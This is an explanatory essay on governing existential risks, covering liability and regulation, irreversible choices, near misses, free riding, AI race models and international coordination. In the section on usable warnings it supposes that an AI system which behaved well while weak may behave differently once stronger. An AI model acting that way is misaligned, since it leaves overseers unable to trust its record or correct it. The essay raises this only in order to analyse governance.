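States also revised the International Health Regulations after a disaster. The 1969 version covered six diseases, which UN News' *Annan welcomes World Health Assembly's new regulations for handling epidemics* (2005) lists as cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, relapsing fever and typhus. It did not cover severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which appeared in China in late 2002 and killed almost 800 people. In May 2005, states approved a new version that added SARS and gave governments a procedure for deciding whether any other outbreak was an international emergency. CIDRAP News' *WHO updates rules to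 prevent spread of disease* (2005) reports that the new version drew especially on the experience of SARS. The new rules entered into force in June 2007, more than four years after SARS spread around the world.

In both cases, however, experts had started work before the disaster. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985, and the revision of the health regulations had begun in 1995. The disasters persuaded governments to adopt ideas that already existed. The record therefore shows that governments are slow to act on foresight until people have died, not that societies can do without it. This delay is a much bigger problem when the first disaster could leave no chance to adopt better rules afterwards.

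### When the harm exceeds what anyone can pay

A defender of reactive governance can reply that the threat of a lawsuit works in advance. A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator requires it to. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1983) analyses when this threat is enough by comparing it with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

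His mathematical version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), puts the second and third points into a formula. A company spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that causes harm h. Society wants it to choose the x that makes x + p(x)h as small as possible. But the company has assets of only y, and there is only a probability q that anyone will sue it, so it minimises

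x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets could remove a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. This would reduce society's expected losses by $10 billion. The company cannot lose more than its $50 billion, so its own expected losses would fall by at most $0.5 billion, or $0.25 billion if there were only an even chance of a lawsuit. A $2 billion precaution would therefore be worth taking for society but not for the company.

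After an extinction, no claimant or court would remain to hold a company liable, so liability would give it no reason to spend anything on prevention. Its owners and staff would still want to stay alive, but they are a tiny fraction of the people at risk. Wiener calls this kind of problem underdeterrence.

Shavell illustrates his results with companies that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. A regulator cannot tell which companies are the most dangerous, so it must require all of them to spend the same amount on care. If it relies on regulation alone, the best amount is $86.12.

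| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better method if society uses only one | Best required spending if it uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the last row, liability is so weak that it adds nothing to regulation. Existential risk is a far more extreme case of this. The regulator may still choose the wrong standard. Shavell thinks that companies often know more about their own risks than the regulator does, and that a uniform standard demands too much of the safest companies and too little of the most dangerous. Much of an early regulator's work on a new technology may therefore be to make companies reveal what they know.

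Compulsory insurance can strengthen companies' incentive to be careful, because an insurer that can observe their precautions will charge careful companies less. But no insurer could cover $1 trillion, and none would have to pay a claim after human extinction, so premiums would not reflect the risk of extinction. Making several companies share the liability does not solve the problem either. A commenter on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* points out that this raises the amount victims could recover by less than a factor of ten.

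The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that courts can compensate, and the same conduct also risked an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose the precaution in the example above would also prevent a smaller accident that has a 20% chance of happening. A $50 billion award for that accident would give the company the full $10 billion incentive, which is 20% of the award. But the award would take everything the company owned, and if the smaller accident were any less likely, the company could not pay enough. The proposal also does nothing about hazards that produce no smaller accidents.

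### Irreversible choices

Delaying a decision has its own value when a mistake would be permanent. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that an ordinary cost-benefit test can wrongly favour an irreversible project because it leaves out the option value of deciding later with better information.

Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of being safe and worth $20 billion, and a 10% chance of doing $150 billion of permanent damage. Launching it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150, or $3 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test. Now suppose five years of laboratory work would reveal whether it is safe, but the delay would cut the benefit to $15 billion. The government could then reject the technology if it proved dangerous, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 15, or $13.5 billion.

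Trial and error would be the better policy if the damage were reversible. If the government could launch the technology, notice the harm and stop after losing $10 billion, launching at once would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10, or $17 billion.

When the harm would be irreversible, the technology has to wait. The government must act early, because a company that would bear little of the loss has no reason to hold back. This argument also assumes that people can learn something during the delay. If five years of laboratory research would reveal nothing, the government would face the same risk later for a smaller benefit. Delay can also do permanent harm, as when patients die waiting for regulators to approve a treatment.

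The British scholar David Collingridge described a related difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments can easily change the course of a new technology, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale in the United States in 1923. Doctors warned of the danger within two years, but measuring the harm to the public took decades, and by then engines and refineries depended on lead. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

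Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised governments to prefer technologies and decisions that they could easily correct if they discovered a mistake. This is good advice for leaded petrol, but it does not help with a hazard whose first clear sign of harm is an existential catastrophe, because governments would never reach the point of knowing enough. They must therefore act on partial knowledge, and should apply Collingridge's advice to their rules by making them easy to relax.

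In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different species. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, the US government issued strict guidelines. These precautions delayed some research, but the government relaxed the guidelines within a few years as evidence suggested that the dangers were smaller than people had feared. *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, a proposal for New Zealand, similarly calls for a national body for such risks that is adaptive as well as anticipatory.

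### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that trying to prevent failures in advance, instead of learning from them, makes people less safe. He dated his letter *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, when public confidence in trial and error was low. He argued that people cannot learn if they may not make mistakes, and that requiring them to know the outcome before they act would prevent anything new, including, in his view, the steam engine.

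Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which tries to prevent dangers, with resilience, the ability to recover from them. He thought that anticipation uses up the resources a society needs for resilience. There is no limit to what might go wrong, so a society that tries to guard against everything becomes poorer and less able to cope with a danger it failed to foresee. Costly rules also drive out small organisations. The few large ones that remain respond to a surprise in the same way, so they can all make the same mistake.

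Premature rules can also increase danger directly. According to a summary of Wildavsky's work on the website Contemporary Thinkers, banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead people to replace it with one they know far less about. Rules that require today's safest practice can also prevent anyone from finding a safer one.

These are serious objections, but many also apply to rules made after disasters, because governments can draw the wrong lesson from real harm too. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations sooner than planned. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that burning more coal and gas instead caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

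But Wildavsky's theory makes an exception where recovery is impossible. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) acknowledged that if a small error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. Ten years later, in *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he still thought resilience was usually better.

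Wildavsky made this exception because of what he called the rule of sacrifice. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of his book by the sociologist James Short, explains that under this rule the stability of a whole system depends on its parts taking risks. Some companies fail, and the economy learns from them. Existential risks threaten the whole, and no larger system exists to benefit from humanity's failure. Short also objects that Wildavsky paid little attention to fairness, since the people who suffer from an error are often not the ones who made it. He adds that environmental damage may pass a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible.

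Wildavsky favoured anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. With many existential risks they can do neither, so by his reasoning they should rely on resilience, but that may not be possible. *Risk and Resilience For Unknown, Unquantifiable, Systemic, and Unlikely/Catastrophic Threats* compares Venice during the Black Death with a future in which humanity faces an AI vastly more powerful than itself. The Venetians did not know that bacteria caused the plague, but they could see that something was spreading and respond to it. People could do little to make humanity more resilient against such an AI.

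Where neither strategy is reliable, two of Wildavsky's arguments still help in choosing precautions, though neither is a reason to wait for the first failure. His point that people can imagine limitless dangers is a good reason to require a plausible mechanism for a hazard before spending much on it. His concern for general capability favours measures that help with several dangers, such as food reserves or faster vaccine production.

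### Near misses and the Cuban missile crisis

Governments could perhaps learn from disasters that almost happen. Airlines do this routinely, though it took a crash to start the practice. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington, D.C., and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same hill after misunderstanding the same instructions. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential system for crews from any airline to report near misses.

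People do not reliably learn from near misses on their own. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants, some of them from NASA, to judge the manager of a fictional space mission. Participants rated the manager almost as highly when the mission escaped failure only by luck as when it simply succeeded. In later experiments with Matthew Cronin on hurricanes, they found that a near miss could make people either more or less careful. People took more precautions if it looked like a disaster that had almost happened, and fewer if it looked like one they had avoided.

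Engineers had a warning before the Chernobyl explosion. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina power station in Lithuania, which used the same type of reactor, showed that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power instead of reducing it. Nobody had corrected the fault by 1986, when it contributed to the explosion.

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws public attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States and found that attention alone rarely changes policy. Much depends on whether an organised group of experts and campaigners is ready with proposals. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed an oil pollution law within 18 months, but it had been debating similar bills for more than a decade.

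The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known near miss with a possible existential catastrophe. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy a long letter suggesting a way out, and American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode it. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline", which was working by the end of August. They used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain the movements of their fleets.

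This was a success. The crisis exposed a specific fault, and the remedy was cheap and benefited both sides. Here too, the idea predated the crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling and others had already argued for a direct link, and the United States had proposed at disarmament talks in April 1962 that governments set up faster communications.

The two governments learned much less about other dangers. American officials did not learn until 1992 that the Soviet forces in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons, which could have turned an invasion into a nuclear war. Many people first heard in 2002 about the Soviet submarine B-59, which the US Navy had tried to force to the surface with practice depth charges. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the exhausted captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo before another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to calm him, though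 other accounts differ. The hotline would not have helped, because the submarine had lost contact with Moscow.

After the Cuban Missile Crisis, some Soviet leaders concluded that they had been forced to back down because they had fewer nuclear weapons than the United States. The Soviet arsenal grew from about 3,000 warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in 1986. The crisis made accidental war less likely in one respect, but it may have made any war that did occur much worse.

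Getting through near misses is also weak evidence of safety. Even if each of ten near misses had a 26% chance of ending in nuclear war, the world would still have had about a 5% chance of avoiding war in all ten.

### Which hazards give a usable warning?

How much people can learn without an existential catastrophe depends on whether smaller events resemble the one they fear.

| Hazard | What people can learn from smaller events | What remains unknown |
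|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | How often objects of each size arrive | How society would cope with a very large impact |
| Natural pandemic | How diseases spread and which measures slow them | Whether the same measures would work against a much deadlier disease |
| Engineered pandemic | How to detect an outbreak and produce vaccines quickly | What an attacker would do to defeat those measures |
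| Nuclear war | How false alarms and failures of communication arise | How far a war would escalate and how badly it would affect the climate |
| Advanced AI | How present systems fail | Whether a far more capable system would fail in the same ways |
| Collider disaster | Almost nothing | Whether the disaster is possible at all |

Governments can learn the most from smaller events in the case of asteroids and natural pandemics, because the small events have the same causes as the large ones and happen often enough to study. They can learn less about nuclear war, because near misses can reveal faults in warning systems but nobody can safely test what happens after the first missiles land.

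It is even harder to learn from failure with engineered pandemics and advanced AI. An attacker can study the defences built after the last outbreak. An AI system that behaved well when it was too weak to do serious damage may behave differently once it is stronger, so a long record of small, correctable failures could give false reassurance. For these hazards, accident reports can usefully supplement foresight but cannot replace it. Scientists assessing the risk of a collider disaster have only theory and indirect evidence, such as the effects of cosmic rays.

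Governments acting on foresight also lack the public alarm that usually turns a proposal into law. Asteroid research was a lucky exception. In 1992 a group working for NASA published a plan to find most of the large asteroids that could hit the Earth, but the plan was not funded. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 crash into Jupiter and leave dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. Before the last fragment had struck, a committee of the US House of Representatives had told NASA to prepare a programme for finding such objects.

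## Why is prevention by single states not enough?

American taxpayers fund NASA's asteroid search, but it helps protect people in every country. A state that pays for global safety bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, so it may refuse to act even when the world as a whole would gain.

### Who pays for everyone's safety?

Suppose a measure costs $20 billion and prevents $100 billion of expected losses around the world. A state that receives 15% of the benefit would gain $15 billion, so paying the full cost itself would leave it $5 billion worse off. If no other state has a larger share, no state acts, and the world misses a net gain of $80 billion.

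A state profits from acting alone only if its share of the total benefit exceeds the cost divided by that benefit, which is 20% here. Two states with shares of 15% and 10% would each lose by acting alone, but they could profit together because their combined share is 25%. If they paid $12 billion and $8 billion, their net gains would be $3 billion and $2 billion. However, each would gain more if somebody else paid, so each has a reason to wait.

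Governments prevent free riding at home by taxing everyone who benefits, but nobody can tax the whole world. According to *Existential Risk* (2017), a Global Priorities Project report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, free riding is especially hard to overcome between states because international law lets each one decide whether to join an agreement. A state that stays out still benefits from the safety that the members pay for.

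Paying reluctant states to join does not always work either. Bostrom warned in 2002 that strategic bargaining could defeat a treaty even if everyone would be better off with it. Suppose a treaty worth $100 billion needs the signatures of ten reluctant states, and each knows that the treaty will fail if it refuses to sign. If each holds out for $12 billion, their demands total $120 billion, which is more than the treaty is worth, and there is no treaty.

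Even a treaty signed by every state would leave out future generations, who receive most of the benefit of prevention but, as Bostrom pointed out, cannot pay for it. Suppose a measure is worth $100 billion to people now alive and $900 billion to later generations. A world state that served only its living citizens would pay at most $100 billion for it. Public debt is a partial remedy, since a government can borrow for prevention and leave later taxpayers to repay the loan. Governments also sometimes protect distant generations without payment. The Global Priorities Project notes that some governments have considered periods of up to a million years when planning nuclear waste storage.

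### Barrett's types of public good

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett classified global public goods by how countries' efforts combine. Four of his types matter most for existential risk.

| Type | What determines the world's safety | Example of a hazard | What states need to agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The largest effort by any one state | An asteroid on course for the Earth | Who acts and who pays |
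| Weakest link | The smallest effort by any state | A disease that can return from its last refuge | Help for the states least able to do their part |
| Aggregate effort | The sum of all efforts | Extreme climate change | How to divide the work and discourage free riding |
| Mutual restraint | Whether every state holds back | Nuclear war | Promises that others can check |

If three states make efforts of 10, 4 and 1, the world gets 10 units of protection when the outcome depends on the single best effort, 1 when it depends on the weakest link, and 15 when it depends on the aggregate effort.

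A single best effort needs the least cooperation, but Bostrom was optimistic about the technology in his example of an asteroid defence built by one state. The Global Priorities Project reported in 2017 that nobody had a feasible way to deflect an object more than a few kilometres across. Other countries would also want a say in the attempt, because a deflection that fell short could move the point of impact from one country to another.

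When safety depends on the weakest link, rich states have a reason to fund prevention in poor ones. Smallpox could have spread again from any country where it survived, so helping Somalia, where the last natural case occurred in 1977, also protected other countries. Climate change is different because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. One country's cuts always help a little, but growth in emissions elsewhere can cancel them out.

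Mutual restraint may cost little money, but a single defector can ruin it. If each of the 193 UN member states independently had a 99% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all of them kept it would be only 14%. Bostrom adds that some future dangers might require each state to monitor every significant group or individual on its territory.

One hazard can involve several of these types. Preventing an engineered pandemic requires restraint from everyone able to make the virus, and laboratory security is only as good as it is at the least careful laboratory. Inventing a vaccine takes only one successful team. A treaty could therefore fund vaccine research generously and still do little about careless laboratories.

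### Races to be first

Restraint is especially hard when every actor wants to finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between teams, which could be companies or states, to build the first powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice*. They think the model can also apply to other technologies that give a large advantage to whoever develops them first.

Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

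Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If they all start at the same safety level and one team lowers its own by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's victory, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

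s = μ/(en)

If this figure is above 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). The table uses this formula, and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, with μ set to 1. At that value, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by abandoning all precautions.

| Number of teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
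|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In these cases, the risk rises with the number of teams and with their enmity. It is always lowest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals', because a team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead. But when enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own. The risk also falls as capability becomes more important to winning. If capability matters enough and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is likely to be a strong team with no need to cut precautions.

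The model also implies that national regulation can help, which Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss. In the first row, the two teams face a 50% risk when neither knows anyone's capability. If one country's law forced its team to take full precautions and the other team knew this, the other team's chance of winning would be 1 − s²/2, where s is its own safety level. Its expected payoff would be s − s³/2, which is greatest when s is about 0.82, up from the 0.5 it chose before. It would win two races in three, and the overall risk would fall to about 12%. One state's rules can therefore reduce the risk substantially even if its rival has none, but removing the remaining risk would require the rival to accept rules too.

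These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that a winner with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and that the teams have no agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements, joint projects and shared technology could reduce enmity or the number of competitors. Some evidence points to similar pressure in practice. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic has said it can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

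### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning actors who are not rivals can put everyone in danger. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several actors could each do something that would affect everyone, and each judges separately whether it is a good idea. If even one of them approves, it happens, so the decision rests with whoever is most optimistic.

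If 20 governments could each do something too dangerous to be worthwhile, and each had a 5% chance of misjudging it, the chance that all 20 would judge correctly would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%. So even if each government were careful, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would act. With five governments the chance would be 23%, and with 100 it would be over 99%.

Solar geoengineering is a plausible example. It would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight into space, probably with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. The Global Priorities Project notes that one state could do this alone, although different regions would struggle to agree on the right amount of cooling. Some states might try to reverse the effect. If a war or pandemic interrupted a large programme for more than a few months, temperatures would rise very quickly.

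Governments could avoid most such mistakes by acting only if a majority agreed. If the 20 governments' errors were independent, the chance that 11 or more made the same mistake would be below one in a billion. But if they all relied on the same flawed study, they would be right or wrong together, and the risk would be 5% with or without a vote. A joint decision is therefore more valuable if governments assess the evidence separately before they meet.

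Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem. If each of the 20 governments has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good measure, there is a 64% chance that at least one will veto it. It would make sense to require wider agreement for dangerous experiments than for protective measures, but governments may disagree about whether a proposal such as solar geoengineering is an experiment or a protection.

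### Does sovereignty protect a state that endangers everyone?

A state might also refuse to accept any joint decision. Bostrom argued in 2002 that respect for its sovereignty would not then excuse inaction. In his example, a laboratory has just built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom. Other laboratories will soon have such machines, and somebody could use one to make self-copying devices that destroy the biosphere before anyone has a defence. Most states accept strict controls, but a few refuse.

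Bostrom thought the other states should try persuasion and pressure first. If those failed, he thought they would have a responsibility to use force, though no more than necessary, and that it might be right to compensate the people of the country they attacked. He considered deciding to go ahead without adequate regulation an act of aggression in itself, because it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions.

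International law supports part of this argument. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in the US state of Washington. It ruled that no state has the right to let its territory be used in a way that causes such injury to another. But the rule applied only if the harm was serious and shown by clear and convincing evidence, which nobody can provide for a catastrophe that has not happened.

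The United Nations Charter allows states to use force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the approval of the Security Council. Five nuclear powers can veto the Council's decisions, so it could hardly authorise force against any of them. Bostrom's example also assumes that everyone can see the danger coming, but governments seldom have such good information. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because they believed it had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors found no stockpiles.

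Even good intelligence can mislead when real threats are rare. Suppose 5% of suspected programmes are truly dangerous, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm about 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Only 32% of the alarms would be correct, so if every alarm led to an attack, about two-thirds of the attacks would hit harmless programmes. An attack on a nuclear-armed state could also start the kind of war that prevention is meant to avoid. The unilateralist's curse applies too, since any one of many states might wrongly conclude that an attack was necessary. Bostrom himself warned in 2013 that people could exploit speculative fears to justify self-serving aggression.

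His argument is convincing in the extreme case he describes, where catastrophe is very likely and everything else has failed. In less certain cases, it supports demands for inspection, export controls and trade restrictions much better than it supports war.

### What single states and small groups can do

States can act before there is a global treaty. Food reserves, secure laboratories and vaccine factories mainly protect the country that pays for them, so free riding is less of an obstacle.

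National self-interest can also justify measures that protect everyone. If a measure is worth 100 times what it costs, any state that receives more than 1% of the benefit would gain by paying for it alone. Shulman and Thornley use this reasoning to argue for American spending, counting only the benefits to Americans. The United States had a similar reason to protect the ozone layer. In the late 1980s its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting ozone-destroying chemicals would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it well over $1 trillion in benefits, even if no other state took part.

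If states neglect measures whose domestic benefits would exceed their cost, however, free riding cannot be the main reason. Governments may doubt the estimates, or find it hard to take unprecedented dangers seriously. A treaty might not change that, so some of the persuasion has to happen within each country.

A small group of states can achieve more than a single state can. According to the Global Priorities Project, the United States and Russia held more than 90% of the world's nuclear weapons in 2017, and only they could fight a war with 4,000 of them. In one climate model, such a war cools the Earth by around 8°C and makes it impossible to grow food for four or five years. These two states could therefore remove much of the worst nuclear danger by themselves.

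A small group can also give outsiders a reason to join. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, agreed to restrict trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out. Similarly, the companies that make the most advanced computer chips and the machines that produce them are based in a few countries, whose governments could set conditions for foreign buyers.

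An agreement among a few states works less well when a dangerous technology is cheap and easy to copy. If an ordinary university laboratory could make a pandemic virus, an agreement among the ten richest countries would not cover laboratories in the more than 180 other states.

### Is AI harder to coordinate than arms control?

Advanced AI may be too widespread for a small group to control. In a preliminary paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI is a harder case than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on all eight features he compares. The table lists four of his contrasts with nuclear weapons, each with a complication.

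| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI, according to Dasdan | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military uses | Uranium enrichment levels help to separate them | Inseparable | Rules could cover the most powerful systems whatever their use |
| Verification | Large plants and detectable materials | Hidden, easily copied software | Training the largest models takes many specialised chips |
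| Cost of entry | Billions of dollars | Hundreds of millions, and falling | Most organisations still cannot afford it |
| Reputation | A mixture of stigma and prestige | Prestige | A serious accident could change this |

Dasdan overstates the contrast when he calls AI development unverifiable, since he himself suggests that controls on computing power could make verification partly possible. He also cites Russia and Ukraine's rapidly growing use of drones as evidence that competition defeats governance. But those two states are at war and have no treaty limiting drones, so their behavior is weak evidence of whether states at peace would keep an agreement.

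His numerical comparison is weaker still. He rates each problem on five conditions, using a scale where each step is ten times the last, and takes the geometric mean. Governing transformative AI scores 3,981 and nuclear rivalry scores 1,000. The gap is a factor of about four, not the orders of magnitude he describes. The ratings are his own, and lowering three of the ratings for transformative AI by one step each would remove the gap. His formula gives 1,585 for today's AI competition, but he puts it at about 1,000, the same as nuclear rivalry.

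It matters more whether a state gains by racing when others hold back. The table gives invented payoffs for one of two states. The figures in brackets include a deduction of 3 for the expected harm from a catastrophe, which both states face if either races.

| This state's choice | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 2 (−1) |
| Race | 8 (5) | 3 (0) |

Dasdan assumes that, leaving catastrophe aside, a state gains more by racing whatever the other state does. Once it counts the expected harm from a catastrophe, it does better to match the other state, racing if the other races and holding back if the other holds back. An agreement to hold back could then survive without an enforcer, provided each state trusted the other or could check what it was doing. But Dasdan acknowledges that decision-makers may ignore the risk of catastrophe. If they do, the agreement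 would need enforcement.

Mengesha compares AI with nuclear safety and pandemic response, and looks at how institutions would cope after prevention fails. States share a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents and must report outbreaks within a set time. Similar arrangements are harder to design for AI because its harms often fit no clear category, and institutions may not have decades to build trust. Mengesha proposes a registry where AI developers, cloud companies and governments would state in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies. The registry would not force anyone to act, but it would let each participant plan around the others.

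Fear of a shared catastrophe may not be enough to produce cooperation. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in a 2012 experiment in which players could avoid a large loss by jointly contributing enough money. Players nearly always cooperated when they knew how much was enough, even if the size of the loss was uncertain, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know the amount needed. Governments face similar uncertainty with AI because nobody knows how capable a system must be before it becomes too dangerous. Better tests of AI systems could reduce this uncertainty and make agreement easier, but Barrett and Dannenberg found in a later experiment that reducing uncertainty helped only once the remaining uncertainty was fairly small.

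## Should all existential risks be governed together?

Most agreements between states deal with one hazard at a time. Nuclear treaties ignore volcanoes, and the groups that track asteroids have no role in a pandemic. Some researchers want governments to handle existential risks together, but "unified governance" can mean three different things:

- **Common assessment:** one group of experts compares the hazards and the measures against them.
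- **Common institutions:** one organisation manages several hazards and has the staff, money or authority to act.
- **Common law:** one set of legal duties applies to every hazard, whichever organisation deals with it.

A government can have one without the others. Britain's National Risk Register compares dozens of dangers, for example, but different ministries deal with them.

### Who governs which hazard

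In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) mapped international arrangements for dealing with eight hazards as they stood in 2019. They chose the hazards using earlier reports and their colleagues' advice. For each one, they gathered a representative rather than complete set of the treaties, UN bodies, national agencies, expert networks and campaign groups that deal with it, and gave their own judgement of what these covered and where the gaps were.

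| Hazard | What arrangements covered in 2019 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Science, emission cuts, adaptation and finance | Tipping points and extreme warming |
| Nuclear war | Arms limits, testing and the spread of weapons | The aftermath of a large war |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | Natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks | Inspections for biological weapons; national capacity to contain outbreaks |
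| Asteroid impact | Detection, warning and research on deflection | Preparation for an impact |
| Super-volcanic eruption | Research and monitoring networks | A global body with a mandate; standard alert levels |
| Solar geoengineering | Non-binding decisions | Binding rules on almost all activities |
| Advanced AI | Voluntary work by companies and researchers | Any direct international law |
| Unknown hazards | Some early foresight work | Almost everything |

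Climate change had some of the widest coverage, while advanced AI, solar geoengineering, super-volcanoes and unknown hazards had the thinnest. The asteroid networks did their narrow technical job well. Wide coverage did not guarantee protection, however. Rhodes and Kemp found that treaties often lacked clear means of enforcement, and that climate agreements focused on average outcomes rather than unlikely extremes.

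They also found that no central body had the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction deals mainly with smaller natural disasters, and a 2012 campaign for a UN ombudsman for future generations failed. Governments have since adopted new rules on AI and pandemics, but Sundaram and Mani report in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that governance still tends to address each hazard separately. They add that some institutions may not realise that a danger they are responsible for could become a global catastrophe.

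It makes sense to have separate institutions for different risks, since volcanologists and weapons inspectors need different skills. But nobody checks whether the effort put into each risk matches the danger. In 2019, the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff and a budget of around €70 million. Biological weapons could do far more damage, yet the convention that bans them had a support unit of three people.

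Volcanoes and asteroids show a similar mismatch between risk and attention. Rhodes and Kemp cite estimates that a super-eruption happens about once in 17,000 years and a globally catastrophic asteroid impact once in several hundred thousand, yet asteroids receive more attention. One explanation is that engineers may be able to deflect an asteroid. Nobody can stop an eruption, which is a reason to prepare more for one, but no global body was responsible for doing so.

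These mismatches are good evidence for common assessment, which some governments have begun to attempt. A 2022 American law requires officials to assess global catastrophic risks and account for them in disaster planning, and in 2024 the research organisation RAND completed an assessment of six hazards for the Department of Homeland Security. The New Zealand proposal, *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, goes further, because its national body would also coordinate the work and stay out of party politics.

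### What the hazards have in common

The UN disaster office and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, keep a list of 302 hazards. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues asked experts which of these could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. From 254 responses, they selected the ten hazards on which respondents agreed most. All 26 people who assessed international armed conflict thought it could escalate, compared with 38 of the 77 who assessed flash floods. The ten also included pandemics, volcanic gases, nuclear weapons and harmful algal blooms. Respondents pointed out that climate change and AI were missing from the original list.

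Stauffer and colleagues then identified ten features such hazards share, and matched each with a weakness in current governance and a smaller disaster that exposed that weakness.

| Shared feature | Weakness in governance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | Inadequate preparation | West African Ebola outbreak, 2014–16 |
| Global reach | Institutions that act only within borders | COVID-19 |
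| Harm that cascades between sectors | Poor coordination | Fukushima, 2011 |
| Irreversible social and economic change | Rigid systems | Financial crisis, 2007–08 |
| Harm beyond the capacity to respond | Overwhelmed services | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 |
| Loss of trust | Fragile cooperation | Cold War |
| Uncertainty and complexity | Poor handling of uncertainty | Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 |
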